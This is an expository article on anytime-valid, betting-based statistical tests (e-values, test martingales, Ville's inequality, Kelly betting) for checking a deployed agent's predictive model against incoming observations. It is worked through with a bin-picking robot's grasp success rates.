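# Anytime-valid tests of a deployed agent's predictive model

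## What does it mean to test an agent's predictive model while the agent is running?

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings, chooses an action and observes what follows. Examples include warehouse robots, self-driving cars and programs that trade shares. Many agents choose their actions with the help of a predictive model, which assigns probabilities to the agent's next observation, given its history so far and the action it has chosen. Testing the model while the agent is running means comparing those probabilities with the observations as they arrive, and raising an alarm when the two disagree by more than chance would explain. Even if the model's probabilities are exactly right, unlikely runs of observations will sometimes occur by chance, and checking after every observation creates many opportunities for a false alarm.

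Suppose a robot picks objects out of a bin. Before each attempt, its model assigns probability 0.9 to a successful grasp. The true probability is 0.8, and each grasp succeeds or fails independently of the others. The robot therefore fails on about one grasp in five but plans for one in ten.

The robot cannot discover this from the model, because the model's confidence is one of its own outputs. With the success rate fixed at 0.9, the model still assigns 0.9 to the eleventh grasp after ten failures in a row. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, gives the example of a robot near a cliff, whose planner can keep a wider margin from the edge if the position estimate comes with an error bar. That helps only if the error bar is correct. Classical systems such as Kalman filters derive their error bars from first principles, Valentin notes, but learned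 components have no such guarantee, so testing against outcomes is the only way to back up their probabilities. If the test runs alongside the agent, the robot can also respond to an alarm by stopping, asking a person for help or handing over control.

### Wrong from the start, or overtaken by drift

The robot's estimate of 0.9 may have been wrong from the first grasp, perhaps because the engineers measured it on objects that were easier to hold. It may also have become wrong months later, when the rubber on the gripper wore smooth.

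Statisticians call a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters gives the true probabilities. Suppose the robot's model has one adjustable success rate for all objects, but the robot actually lifts dry objects 95% of the time and wet ones 65% of the time. If half the objects are wet, the best setting is 0.8, which matches the average success rate but is wrong for every grasp, and more data will not fix this. If the true rate were instead 0.8 for every object and the model's rate were set to 0.9, the problem would be milder because the robot could learn the correct setting.

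Drift is a change over time in the process that generates the observations, and it can make a model wrong even if the model itself hasn't changed. Drift can be sudden, as when a new supplier's crates arrive overnight, or gradual, as with the worn rubber.

The difference matters for testing because a good record can hide a recent fault. Suppose the robot succeeds at the predicted rate of 0.9 for 500 grasps, then at a rate of 0.8 for the next 50. On average it will have 490 successes where the model predicts 495. That shortfall of five is well within ordinary variation, since the standard deviation is about 7. Over the last 50 grasps alone, the average shortfall is also five, but the standard deviation is only about 2.

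### The ordinary test

A statistical test begins with a null hypothesis, the claim being tested. Here it is that each grasp succeeds with probability 0.9. The tester picks a summary of the data, such as the number of failures, and computes a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis holds. A small p-value is evidence against the hypothesis, and by convention many testers reject the hypothesis when the p-value is 5% or below.

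One failed grasp doesn't show that the model is wrong, because the model gives failure a probability of 0.1. Over 100 grasps, the model predicts ten failures on average and gives 16 or more a probability of 0.04, so an operator who checks only once, after grasp 100, rejects the model if there are at least 16 failures. If the model is right, this rule still has a 4% chance of rejecting it, which is a false alarm. If the true success rate is 0.8, the rule rejects the model about 87% of the time.

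Passing the test does not prove the model right. A robot that lifts dry objects 95% of the time and wet ones 85% of the time would, with equal numbers of each, succeed 90% of the time on average, as the model predicts. Valentin points out more generally that no finite sample can establish that each forecast matches the true distribution for its own circumstances. A sample can, however, contradict a consequence of that claim, and the choice of consequence determines which errors the test can find.

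### Measuring how wrong a model is

Counting failures works when every prediction is the same, but most agents' predictions vary from step to step and have to be scored on a common scale. The usual scale is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what happened. For the robot, the loss is −ln 0.9 (about 0.105) for a success and −ln 0.1 (about 2.303) for a failure. If the model had assigned probability 0 to something that then happened, the loss would be infinite.

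When the true success rate is 0.8, the robot's model averages a loss of 0.545 per grasp. A model that used the correct 0.8 would average 0.500, because nobody can foresee which particular grasps will fail. The gap between the two averages is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define it with natural logarithms, which puts it in units called nats. With p for the true probabilities and q for the model's,

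KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)],

where the sum runs over the possible observations x. For the robot this gives

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.044 nats per grasp.

Raw log loss can mislead an operator who watches it for drift. If the success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the model's average loss rises from 0.325 to 0.545. Only a fifth of that rise comes from the model's error. The rest occurs because grasps with a success rate of 0.8 are harder to predict than grasps with a rate of 0.9, so even the best possible model's loss would rise by that amount.

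KL divergence also determines how fast evidence can build up. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) measures the evidence for one set of predictions over another by the difference in their total log loss. This difference is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable one set of predictions made the data than the other did. When one set matches the true probabilities, the evidence for it grows on average by the KL divergence with each observation. After 100 grasps, the robot's model has a total log loss about 4.4 nats higher on average than the true rate's, so on a typical record the true rate makes the data roughly 85 times more probable than the model does.

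The size of an error in percentage points is a poor guide to how quickly it shows up. A model that assigns 0.5 when the truth is 0.4 is also off by ten points, but the divergence is 0.020 nats, less than half the robot's. The robot's error shows up faster because a rare event happens twice as often as its model predicts.

### What goes wrong when the test runs after every grasp

Suppose that instead of waiting for 100 grasps, the operator computes the p-value after each one and stops the robot as soon as the p-value is 5% or less. Over the first 20 grasps, this means she stops the robot if the second failure comes by grasp 3, the third by grasp 8, the fourth by grasp 14 or the fifth by grasp 20.

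At any single grasp, a correct model has less than a 5% chance of being over the line. But the operator checks after every grasp, and a single crossing raises an alarm that stands even if the record would later have recovered. The probability of a false alarm is therefore 5.4% by grasp 8 and 9.1% by grasp 20, nearly double the 5% she expects.

Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated how much repeated testing raises the false-positive rate in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969). Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, reprints some of their results for a two-sided test at the 5% level after every observation. The binary results assume a true success chance of one half, so the numbers do not transfer exactly to a robot with a success chance of 0.9, but the false-positive rate grows similarly.

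| Observations, with a test after each | False alarms, binary outcomes | False alarms, normally distributed measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5% | 19.4% |
| 20 | 10.7% | 24.8% |
| 50 | 17.1% | 32.0% |
| 100 | 22.7% | 37.4% |

The binary column starts low because five or fewer yes-or-no outcomes cannot produce a significant result. Even five heads in five tosses has a two-sided p-value above 6%. A simulation in Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014), with 10,000 runs for each entry, came close to the exact binary figures and reached 26% at 150 observations. For normal measurements, *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives 8% after two looks, 14% after five and 53% after a thousand. With unlimited looks, the figure is 100%.

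The probability of a false alarm grows more slowly than it would if each look used fresh data, in which case a hundred looks would raise at least one false alarm 99.4% of the time. Successive looks share most of their data, as the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* explains, so a look just after a pass will usually pass too. Looks far apart share much less. By grasp 1,000, nine-tenths of the record is newer than grasp 100, so the test has had something close to a fresh chance to raise a false alarm. An endless run has infinitely many such chances, and the probability of a false alarm at each does not shrink to zero, so a false alarm eventually becomes certain.

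Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace this problem to the 1940s, when William Feller noticed it in research on extrasensory perception. They also cite an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding to collect more data. A researcher who does this might check five or ten times, while a monitor that checks every grasp of a robot grasping once a minute makes a thousand checks in under 17 hours.

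Medical statisticians correct for repeated looks at trial data by demanding a smaller p-value at each look. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes McPherson's two-page version for clinicians, in which ten uncorrected looks raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to nearly 20%, and a threshold of 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%. Pocock's table lowers the threshold to 0.75% for 20 looks, provided that investigators fix the number of looks in advance. Later "alpha-spending" methods let investigators divide the 5% among looks without first settling their number or timing. As *Sequential Analysis* presents them, these methods still work towards a planned final sample, and investigators must not base the decision to look on the data.

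A deployed agent fits these conditions badly because it may run indefinitely, and people tend to inspect it when its results look odd. The operator also can't rely on one very strict threshold, because *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) shows that no constant significance requirement can work for a test of unlimited length. The operator needs an anytime-valid test, which keeps its error guarantee however often anyone checks the result and whenever they stop. The main modern construction uses e-values, nonnegative statistics whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1.

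### Two limits on false alarms

An operator can limit false alarms in two ways. One is to cap the false-alarm probability, the chance that the monitor ever sounds an alarm when the null hypothesis holds. A 5% cap covers the agent's whole working life, however long that is. The other is to set a minimum average run length (ARL), the expected time to the first false alarm when nothing changes. With an ARL of at least 10,000 grasps, a monitor on a sound model runs for an average of at least 10,000 grasps before its first false alarm.

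The two guarantees allow very different numbers of false alarms. In a fleet of 50 robots that each make 1,000 grasps a day with a correct model, the 5% bound means we would expect at most two or three robots ever to raise a false alarm. With an ARL of exactly 10,000 and a restart after each alarm, the fleet would produce about five false alarms a day. The 5% bound also makes the ARL infinite, because a monitor has at least a 95% chance of never raising an alarm when the model is correct. An ARL bound does not provide a comparable limit on the probability of a false alarm. If false alarms occur at a constant rate, a monitor with an ARL of 10,000 has nearly a 10% chance of raising one in the first 1,000 grasps.

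The lifetime bound makes sense when a single false alarm is very disruptive, for example because the robot is taken out of service and the model is sent back for retraining. It also suits testing whether the model was right to begin with, since one rejection settles the question. An ARL bound makes more sense for long-term monitoring for drift, when an alarm means a technician spends ten minutes on the gripper and the monitor then restarts. Classical change detectors such as CUSUM usually come with an ARL bound.

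A monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy both bounds, so they are useful only alongside a measure of how quickly the monitor detects a change. When the change happens partway through the run, this measure is the detection delay, which is the number of observations between the change and the alarm. The lifetime bound leads to longer delays for late changes because its 5% limit has to cover an unlimited future. A monitor that satisfies it therefore needs stronger evidence before it raises an alarm, and the robot drops more objects in the meantime.

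## How does betting against the model produce a test that can be checked at any time?

An operator who doubts the robot's model can bet imaginary money against it at the odds it implies. If the model's probabilities are right, those odds are fair and no betting strategy has an expected profit, but if they are wrong, someone with better probabilities can make money. The operator's winnings measure the evidence against the model, and they remain valid evidence however often she checks them.

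### Betting on one grasp at a time

Before each grasp, the operator writes down a rival forecast, q, beside the model's forecast, p. She starts with one unit of money and bets all her money on each grasp. When outcome x occurs, her money is multiplied by q(x)/p(x). Suppose she always gives success a probability of 0.8, while the model gives it 0.9. A success then multiplies her money by 0.8/0.9 = 8/9, so she loses a ninth of it. A failure multiplies it by 0.2/0.1 = 2.

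If the model is right, the expected factor is

0.9 × 8/9 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.

Every rival forecast gives the same answer, because the model's probabilities cancel:

Σ p(x) × q(x)/p(x) = Σ q(x) = 1.

The betting function sets the payoff S(x) for each possible outcome x, and the operator has to fix it before she sees the outcome. If the payoff is never negative and its expected value under the model's forecast p is 1, then q(x) = p(x)S(x) is a rival forecast, so choosing a bet is the same as choosing a rival forecast.

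The payoff from a single bet is an e-value because it is never negative and its expected value under the null hypothesis is 1. The operator's wealth is the running product of the payoffs. This wealth is a test martingale, meaning it starts at 1, never goes below zero and, under the null hypothesis, has an expected next value equal to its current value.

After 20 grasps with 6 failures, the operator's wealth is (8/9)¹⁴ × 2⁶, or about 12.3. If the next grasp fails, the wealth doubles to about 24.6.

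If the model is correct, the operator's wealth usually falls, but its expected value stays at 1 because a few unlikely records produce large gains. After 100 grasps with the predicted ten failures, she has 0.026 units left. A record with 20 failures in 100 grasps, which has a probability of about 0.001 under the model, would leave her with 85 units.

### Ville's inequality and the alarm threshold

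The operator sounds an alarm as soon as her wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm probability she is willing to accept. For a 5% limit, the threshold is 20. By Ville's inequality, the probability that her wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α under the null hypothesis.

The proof is short. Suppose the operator stops betting when her wealth first reaches 1/α and keeps the money. Each grasp before that point multiplies her wealth by a factor with expected value 1, and each grasp afterwards leaves it unchanged. Her expected wealth after any number n of grasps is therefore still 1. Let A(n) be the probability that she has reached 1/α by grasp n. In those cases she holds at least 1/α, and in all other cases she holds at least zero, so

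1 ≥ A(n) × 1/α, which gives A(n) ≤ α.

This is true for every n. As n grows, A(n) rises towards the probability that she ever reaches 1/α, so that probability is at most α too.

The proof does not depend on a planned sample size or a schedule for checking the results. The same reasoning shows that the bettor's expected wealth is at most 1 whenever she stops, as long as she decides to stop without seeing future outcomes. Repeated p-value checks do not have this guarantee.

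The 5% bound is slightly conservative here. Ramdas and colleagues explain that Ville's inequality is loose mainly because wealth that moves in jumps usually overshoots the threshold. The robot's bettor can cross 20 only when a grasp fails and her wealth doubles, so she lands between 20 and 40. If the model is right, her wealth shrinks to zero on every run that never crosses, so the runs that do cross account for all of her expected wealth of 1. The true false-alarm probability must then lie between 2.5% and 5%.

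A test that can be checked at any time needs stronger evidence to reject the model than a test with a single planned look. An operator who had planned to look only at grasp 20 would have computed a p-value of 0.011 for six or more failures and rejected the model. The bettor's wealth of 12.3 is not enough to reject it, so the bettor has to keep watching.

Ville's inequality also requires the bettor to stake only money she has. A casino gambler with unlimited credit who doubles his stake after every loss is practically certain to come out ahead, so his profit would be no evidence against the odds. *Testing by betting while borrowing and bargaining* (Wang, Koolen and Ramdas, 2026) works out how the threshold must change if the bettor can borrow. If the threshold depends only on her total debt and remains finite for some nonzero debt, it must exceed 1/α even on runs where she never borrows. The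 paper can avoid this increase by dividing her wealth by the ratio by which each loan enlarged her stake. But this leaves exactly what the same bets would have earned without loans, so borrowing adds no evidence.

### From gamblers' ruin to e-values

Jean Ville introduced the test martingale in 1939 and called his inequality the theorem of gamblers' ruin. According to Ramdas and Wang, he wanted to expose flaws in Richard von Mises's theory of random sequences, not to test scientific hypotheses.

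Abraham Wald founded sequential analysis in the 1940s, using the same running likelihood ratio. His sequential probability ratio test continues until the ratio is high enough to reject the null hypothesis or low enough to accept it. Ramdas and Wang simulated a version of this test on a coin that is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time, with both error rates limited to 5%. The best fixed-sample test needs 280 tosses, while Wald's test needed about 139 on average when the coin was biased and slightly fewer when it was fair.

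Wald designed one stopping rule for each problem. In the late 1960s, Herbert Robbins and Donald Darling developed tests that never have to accept the null hypothesis and can keep collecting data forever, which is closer to what a monitor does. Vladimir Vovk and Glenn Shafer later rebuilt much of probability theory around a game in which a forecaster offers odds and a sceptic bets against them. Between 2018 and 2020, several groups, including those of Peter Grünwald and Aaditya Ramdas, published closely related methods under different names. Ramdas and Wang recall settling on the term "e-value" with Shafer, Vovk and Grünwald during a video call in 2020.

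### Wealth is a difference in log loss

The wealth is the likelihood ratio of the rival to the model, so its logarithm is the model's cumulative log loss minus the rival's:

ln(wealth) = Σ ln [q(x)/p(x)] = Σ [−ln p(x)] − Σ [−ln q(x)].

Over the 20 grasps with 6 failures, the model's total loss is 15.29 nats and the rival's is 12.78. The difference is 2.51 nats, and e^2.51 is about 12.3, the wealth computed earlier. Since ln 20 is about 3.0, a 5% test raises an alarm once the rival's total loss is about 3.0 nats lower than the model's.

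Outcomes that are hard for everyone to predict raise both totals, so the difference between them is a better guide than the model's raw loss. This difference can also be read as a difference in storage space. Ramdas and colleagues describe the link between probabilities and codes. Under that link, when the difference reaches the alarm threshold, a code built from the rival forecast would store the record in about 4.3 fewer bits than one built from the model.

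### When the agent chooses what it will observe

A robot's past results affect what it does next. After three failures in a row, it might leave the slippery bottles and pick up cardboard boxes instead. The betting test still works on the resulting record, even though nobody planned that sample of grasps in advance.

The model assigns its probabilities after the robot has chosen an action, so the operator can bet at that point too. Write h for the history so far and a for the chosen action. Then, for every h and a,

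Σ p(x | h, a) × q(x | h, a)/p(x | h, a) = 1.

The odds are fair for both bottles and boxes, so they remain fair however the robot chooses between them. Suppose the model gives a box a 0.95 chance of success and the rival gives it 0.9. A success multiplies the wealth by 0.9/0.95 and a failure multiplies it by 2, so the expected factor under the model is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. The wealth carries over from the bottles to the boxes without adjustment.

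The operator doesn't need to know how the robot chooses its actions. The probability of a complete record is a product of action probabilities and observation probabilities. The action probabilities are the same whether the observations follow the model or the rival, so they cancel in the likelihood ratio. The test also stays valid if the robot sees the current wealth and acts on it, because the wealth depends only on the past. Ramdas and colleagues make a similar point about scientists, who can switch to a different experiment on the next round without invalidating the bets they have already made.

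The guarantee applies only if the model's probabilities are correct given everything that influenced the choice of action, the choice of bet and the decision to stop. Suppose a bin holds equal numbers of dry and wet objects, and the robot succeeds with 95% of the dry ones and 85% of the wet ones. The model gives every object a 0.9 probability of success because its inputs do not show moisture. If a technician can tell which objects are wet and sends only those to the robot, the failure rate becomes 15% instead of the predicted 10%. The operator's wealth then tends to rise, even though the model was right on average for the original bin.

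The guarantee also covers only false alarms. A robot that stops picking up wet objects after a few failures may never collect enough evidence to show that its model is wrong about them.

### What the bettor and the record have to get right

The operator must commit to each bet before the outcome. In practice, the monitoring software should store the model's forecast, the rival forecast and the time of both before the gripper closes. The rival can use everything in the past record, including its own mistakes, but it can't use the result of the current grasp. (How to choose a good rival is a separate question, since a poor one weakens the test without causing false alarms.)

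She also has to choose one betting strategy. If she runs 50 strategies on the same record and reports the most profitable, she is likely to find a large profit even if the model is correct. Ramdas and colleagues call this "e-hacking" and warn that e-values don't prevent it.

The record needs to contain every grasp since the betting began. Suppose the model is right, but the software logs every failure and only half the successes. Failures then make up 18% of the logged grasps instead of 10%. The wealth grows by about 0.03 nats per logged grasp and would typically pass 20 after roughly a hundred of them.

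The operator doesn't need to know why the record ended when it did. Ramdas and Wang illustrate this with eight coin tosses, seven of them heads. For a fair coin, the p-value is 0.035 if the experimenter planned eight tosses, but 0.078 if she planned to stop after five heads in a row. Someone who receives only the data cannot tell which p-value is correct. A bettor who gave heads a probability of 0.8 on each toss would have 10.7 units under either plan.

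If the rival assigns probability zero to an outcome that then occurs, the wealth falls to zero and stays there, so the test can no longer find errors, whatever evidence arrives later. The operator should therefore choose a rival that assigns positive probability to every outcome that has positive probability under the model.

### Models that are still learning

Many agents update their models as they work. The operator can still compare each new prediction with a rival forecast, but she has to decide which claim about the model to test.

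Suppose the robot's model includes two possible success rates, 0.9 and 0.8, with prior weights of 0.99 and 0.01. It updates these weights by Bayes' rule after each grasp. The true rate is 0.8. The model's first prediction is 0.899, and its predictions approach 0.8 as failures accumulate.

#### Testing the current predictions

The most direct null hypothesis is that each prediction is true when the model makes it. The operator bets against those predictions with a constant forecast of 0.8. If L is the likelihood ratio of 0.8 to 0.9, her wealth against the learning model is

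L / (0.99 + 0.01 L).

After 21 grasps with 7 failures, L is 24.6 and her wealth is 19.9, just below the alarm threshold of 20. With a true rate of 0.8, L eventually grows without limit and her wealth approaches 100, so it is certain to pass 20 at some point, even though the model includes the true rate and is converging on it.

Whether this alarm is a mistake depends on what the operator wanted to know. The early predictions were wrong, and the robot acted on them. But she would be wrong to conclude from the alarm that the model can't learn the true rate.

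The 5% limit does hold on average if the prior describes how the true rates arise. In a large fleet where 99% of the robots have a true rate of 0.9 and 1% have a true rate of 0.8, at most 5% of the fleet would ever raise an alarm, but that could include every robot with a rate of 0.8. Polson and colleagues draw the same distinction for Bayes factors, which compare mixtures of models. A Bayes factor is a valid e-value when the prior mixture generates the data, but not necessarily when a single model in the mixture does.

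#### Raising the threshold

The operator can protect the true setting by demanding more evidence. Let m be the probability that the learning model has assigned to the whole record, obtained by multiplying its successive predictions. For a Bayesian mixture, m is the weighted sum of the probabilities under its possible settings. If the true setting assigns probability p* to the record and has prior weight w, then m ≥ w p*. The bettor's wealth therefore satisfies

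q/m ≤ (1/w) × q/p*.

When p* is the truth, the ratio q/p* is a test martingale, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. It follows that the probability that q/m ever reaches the higher threshold 1/(wα) is also at most α.

With w = 0.01 and α = 0.05, the threshold rises from 20 to 2,000. On the log scale, it rises by ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, from 3.0 to 7.6. A rival that gains 0.044 nats per grasp would need roughly 100 more grasps to reach it. In the example, the bettor who knows the true rate can never have more than 100 units, so she never triggers an alarm.

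The operator doesn't know which setting is true, so she can't look up its prior weight. Instead, she chooses a minimum weight, and the guarantee covers every setting with at least that much prior weight.

This method gives no protection when the prior is continuous, because each exact success rate then has zero weight. Suppose a model starts with a uniform prior over all rates from 0 to 1, and the true rate is 0.8. A rival that always predicts 0.8 has about 10 units of wealth after 100 grasps with 20 failures, and about 20 after 400 grasps with 80 failures. Its wealth keeps growing roughly with the square root of the number of grasps, so it will eventually pass any threshold.

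#### Testing the whole class

The operator may instead want to know whether any setting of the model could be right. Her null hypothesis then contains a whole class of distributions, such as every constant success rate between 0 and 1. To test it, she divides the rival's likelihood by the highest likelihood that any member of the class achieves on the record so far:

E = q(record) / max p(record), with the maximum taken over the class.

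Because the denominator of E is the maximum over the class, E is at most q/p for every member p. If p is true, q/p is a test martingale, so by Ville's inequality the probability that E ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This holds whichever member is true, so the ordinary threshold of 20 (for α = 0.05) works without prior weights.

Ramdas and colleagues credit this method, called universal inference, to Larry Wasserman, Ramdas and Sivaraman Balakrishnan, who published it in 2020. The ratio's numerator comes from the rival, which must predict each grasp in advance, while the software refits the denominator to the full record after every grasp. Two familiar alternatives lack the general guarantee. Fitting both the numerator and the denominator with hindsight exaggerates the evidence against the class, and averaging over the class in the denominator can give too much weight to members that fit badly.

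A rival that always forecasts 0.8 can never win, because it belongs to the class and its likelihood cannot exceed the highest likelihood in the class. The operator needs a rival that uses a pattern the class leaves out. Suppose she gives success a probability of 0.95 for dry objects and 0.65 for wet ones. In 40 grasps, the robot fails once on 20 dry objects and seven times on 20 wet ones. The best constant rate for this record is 0.8, and E is about 22, which is enough to reject the hypothesis that the success rate is the same for all grasps.

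Rejecting the class means concluding that the model is misspecified. The robot's current prediction can still be poor when the test does not reject the class, because the model may contain the true rate while the robot is still far from learning it. An operator who needs to know whether the robot can safely act now should test its current predictions.

The statistic E is an e-process, meaning that its value at any stopping time is an e-value under every distribution in the null hypothesis. In betting terms, the operator plays a separate game against each of these distributions, and E is her lowest wealth across all the games. Every test martingale is an e-process, but the lowest wealth across many games need not be a test martingale, because the game with the lowest wealth can change over time.

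### Products, averages and anytime p-values

An operator can combine e-values from robots that work independently by multiplying them. If two such robots use the same model and their monitors have reached 5 and 6, the combined wealth is 30. This is evidence against the claim that the model is right for both robots, even though neither monitor would have raised an alarm alone.

Payoffs from successive bets can also be multiplied, provided that each has an expected value of at most 1 given everything before it. A second operator can therefore take over the first one's wealth and design her own bets. But she can't discard a losing record and start again with one unit, because each restart would give her another chance to reach 20.

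Two e-values from the same grasps generally cannot be multiplied. Suppose one rival predicts 0.8 and another predicts 0.6. After 20 grasps with 6 failures they have about 12.3 and 14.0 units, and the product is over 170. But if the model is right, a success multiplies that product by 16/27 and a failure multiplies it by 8, so the expected factor is

0.9 × 16/27 + 0.1 × 8 = 4/3.

The product would grow by a third per grasp in expectation against a correct model, so it is not an e-value.

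The operator can average the two e-values instead, which gives about 13.2. An average of e-values is always an e-value, however strongly they depend on one another, as long as she chooses the weights without looking at the data. If one of two equally weighted rivals loses everything, the average is still half the other's wealth, so including a useless rival lowers the logarithm of her wealth by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. In the robot's case, one failure adds the same amount. Ramdas and colleagues report a result by Vovk and Wang that averaging is essentially the only symmetric rule worth using when nothing is known about the dependence.

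For users who still want a p-value, 1 divided by the highest wealth reached so far is an anytime-valid one. If the null hypothesis holds, the probability that it ever falls to α or below is at most α. If the robot monitor's highest wealth so far is 12.3, the anytime-valid p-value is 0.081. It falls to 0.041 if the next grasp fails.

The anytime p-value can never rise. If the robot then makes 20 successful grasps in a row, the wealth drops from 24.6 to about 2.3, but the p-value stays at 0.041. Ramdas and Wang think this can exaggerate the evidence, and compare it to judging a company by the most money it ever had. The alarm remains valid, but someone deciding what to do a day later should also look at the current wealth.

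### Could a completely different method do better?

Any test that limits the lifetime false-alarm probability to α is equivalent to waiting for some e-process to reach 1/α, even if the test wasn't designed as a bet. Ramdas and Wang prove this by setting the wealth to zero until the test raises an alarm and to 1/α from then on. The probability of a false alarm by any stopping time is at most α, so the expected wealth at that time is at most α × 1/α = 1. The wealth is therefore an e-process, and it reaches 1/α exactly when the test raises an alarm.

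That construction is valid but wasteful, because it reports no evidence until the alarm. A stronger theorem concerns admissible methods, which no other valid method can improve on in some cases without doing worse in others. Ramdas and colleagues cite work from 2020 showing that, in a strong sense, admissible anytime-valid tests, p-values and e-processes must all rely on nonnegative martingales. When the null hypothesis is a single set of predictions, as with the robot's fixed 0.9, for any e-process there is a test martingale that always does at least as well. An operator who wants a lifetime guarantee for such a model therefore loses nothing by using only bets against it.

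The theorem is less complete for a class of distributions. Under a technical condition, every admissible e-process is the lowest wealth across a family of betting games, one for each distribution in the class. But not every e-process of that form is admissible. Universal inference, for example, has this form, but Ramdas and colleagues note known cases where another e-process beats it.

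## How should the bets be placed, and how soon do they expose a wrong model?

Any rival forecast that the operator fixes in advance keeps false alarms under the limit, so she can choose hers purely by how fast it makes her wealth grow when the model is wrong.

### Why bettors maximise expected log wealth

Suppose the operator knows that grasps succeed with probability 0.8, and tries to make her expected wealth as large as possible. If her rival forecast gives success a probability q, the expected factor per grasp is

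0.8 × q/0.9 + 0.2 × (1 − q)/0.1 ≈ 2 − 1.11q.

This is largest at q = 0, so she would stake everything on failure, and her expected wealth would double with each grasp. But a single successful grasp would leave her with nothing. After five grasps her expected wealth would be 32 units, but she would have only a 1-in-3,125 chance of holding 100,000 units and would otherwise have nothing.

A monitor needs wealth that grows on nearly every run. Wealth is a product of payoffs, so its logarithm is a sum, and over many independent grasps the average term approaches the expected logarithm of one payoff. A bettor who maximises this expected logarithm will almost certainly end up with more wealth than a bettor whose expected logarithm is lower. Statisticians call this Kelly betting, after a 1956 paper by John Kelly. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) point out in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast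 calibration* that Kelly analysed bettors with one definite alternative in mind, not bettors who learn as they go.

With p* for the true probabilities, p for the model's and q for the rival's,

expected log payoff = Σ p*(x) ln [q(x)/p(x)] = KL(p*, p) − KL(p*, q).

The last term is zero when the rival forecast matches the truth and positive otherwise. The best possible growth rate is therefore KL(p*, p), the model's divergence from the truth, which is 0.0444 nats per grasp for the robot. A bettor using a rival forecast that is also wrong still makes money if that forecast is closer to the truth than the model is.

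### How many grasps an alarm takes

The alarm sounds when the log of the wealth reaches ln(1/α). At a growth rate of KL nats per observation, this takes about

ln(1/α) / KL

observations. For the robot that is 67 grasps at α = 0.05 and 156 at α = 0.001, so a false-alarm limit fifty times stricter costs a little over twice the delay. The table gives the same estimate for other rival forecasts when the true rate is 0.8.

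| Rival's probability of success | Growth per grasp (nats) | Grasps at α = 0.05 | Grasps at α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.035 | 85 | 195 |
| 0.80 | 0.044 | 67 | 156 |
| 0.75 | 0.037 | 80 | 185 |
| 0.70 | 0.019 | 160 | 370 |
| 0.60 | −0.047 | wealth shrinks | wealth shrinks |

Moderate mistakes about the size of the model's error reduce the winnings only slightly, but bets based on a rival that puts the success rate below about two-thirds lose money, because that rival is further from the truth than the model.

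The formula slightly understates the average delay because the wealth overshoots the threshold. For independent grasps, the average log wealth at the alarm equals 0.0444 times the average number of grasps (Wald's identity). The wealth at the alarm is between 20 and 40 units, so its logarithm is between 3.0 and 3.7, and the average delay is between 67 and 83 grasps. The delay in individual runs has a standard deviation of roughly 60 grasps. Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections*, derives upper limits on the chance that such a test has raised no alarm by a given time. For the robot, one of these limits is 21% after 300 grasps and 4% after 500.

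### No valid test is faster on average

Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2026) prove in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* that betting on the true rate is close to the best any method can do. They consider tests that raise a false alarm with probability at most α and are certain to raise an alarm eventually if the model is wrong. When the observations are independent draws from one distribution, every such test needs at least ln(1/α)/KL observations on average, whatever the value of α.

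When the test stops, the truth's average log-likelihood advantage over the model is KL times the average number of observations. This is the divergence between the two hypotheses on the full record. Keeping only whether an alarm sounded discards information, which cannot increase the divergence. An alarm has probability 1 if the truth generates the data and at most α if the model does, so the divergence that remains is at least ln(1/α). KL times the average number of observations must therefore also be at least ln(1/α).

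For the robot, any valid test at the 5% level needs at least 67 grasps on average, and the bettor who forecasts 0.8 needs at most 16 more than that. This gap does not widen as α shrinks, while the minimum grows, so the gap becomes a negligible fraction of the minimum. The minimum applies only to the average, and a lucky run can be much shorter. Failures on the first five grasps would take the bettor to 32 units.

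If the null hypothesis is a whole class of models, the relevant divergence is from the truth to the closest member of the class. The robot lifts dry objects 95% of the time and wet ones 65% of the time, and it attempts equal numbers of each. The divergence from these true rates to the closest constant success rate averages 0.077 nats per grasp, so an operator who tests whether any constant rate could be right needs at least 39 grasps on average.

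Agrawal and colleagues also show that many practical tests match the bound as α shrinks. But a test can miss the bound even if the bettor's wealth eventually grows at the best possible rate. In one of their examples, the bettor waits before her first bet for a time that depends on the first observation. The wait is finite on every run but infinite on average, so the test's average delay is also infinite.

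### Models that are only slightly wrong

The divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the error. If the true success rate is 0.89 instead of 0.8, the divergence from the model's 0.9 is 0.00054 nats, and even a bettor who knows the true rate needs about 5,500 grasps to reject the model at the 5% level.

A bettor who doesn't know the size of the error has to wait longer still. Agrawal and colleagues show that, for a fixed α below one half, the average delay for small errors must grow at least in proportion to

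(1/KL) × ln ln (1/KL).

Small errors take longer to show up than large ones, so an operator who wants to catch errors of every size has to leave some chance of an alarm in each of infinitely many stretches of time, from the first hundred grasps to the millionth and beyond. A correct model then has some chance of a false alarm in each stretch too, and those chances must add up to no more than α. The operator can meet that limit only by demanding somewhat stronger evidence in later stretches.

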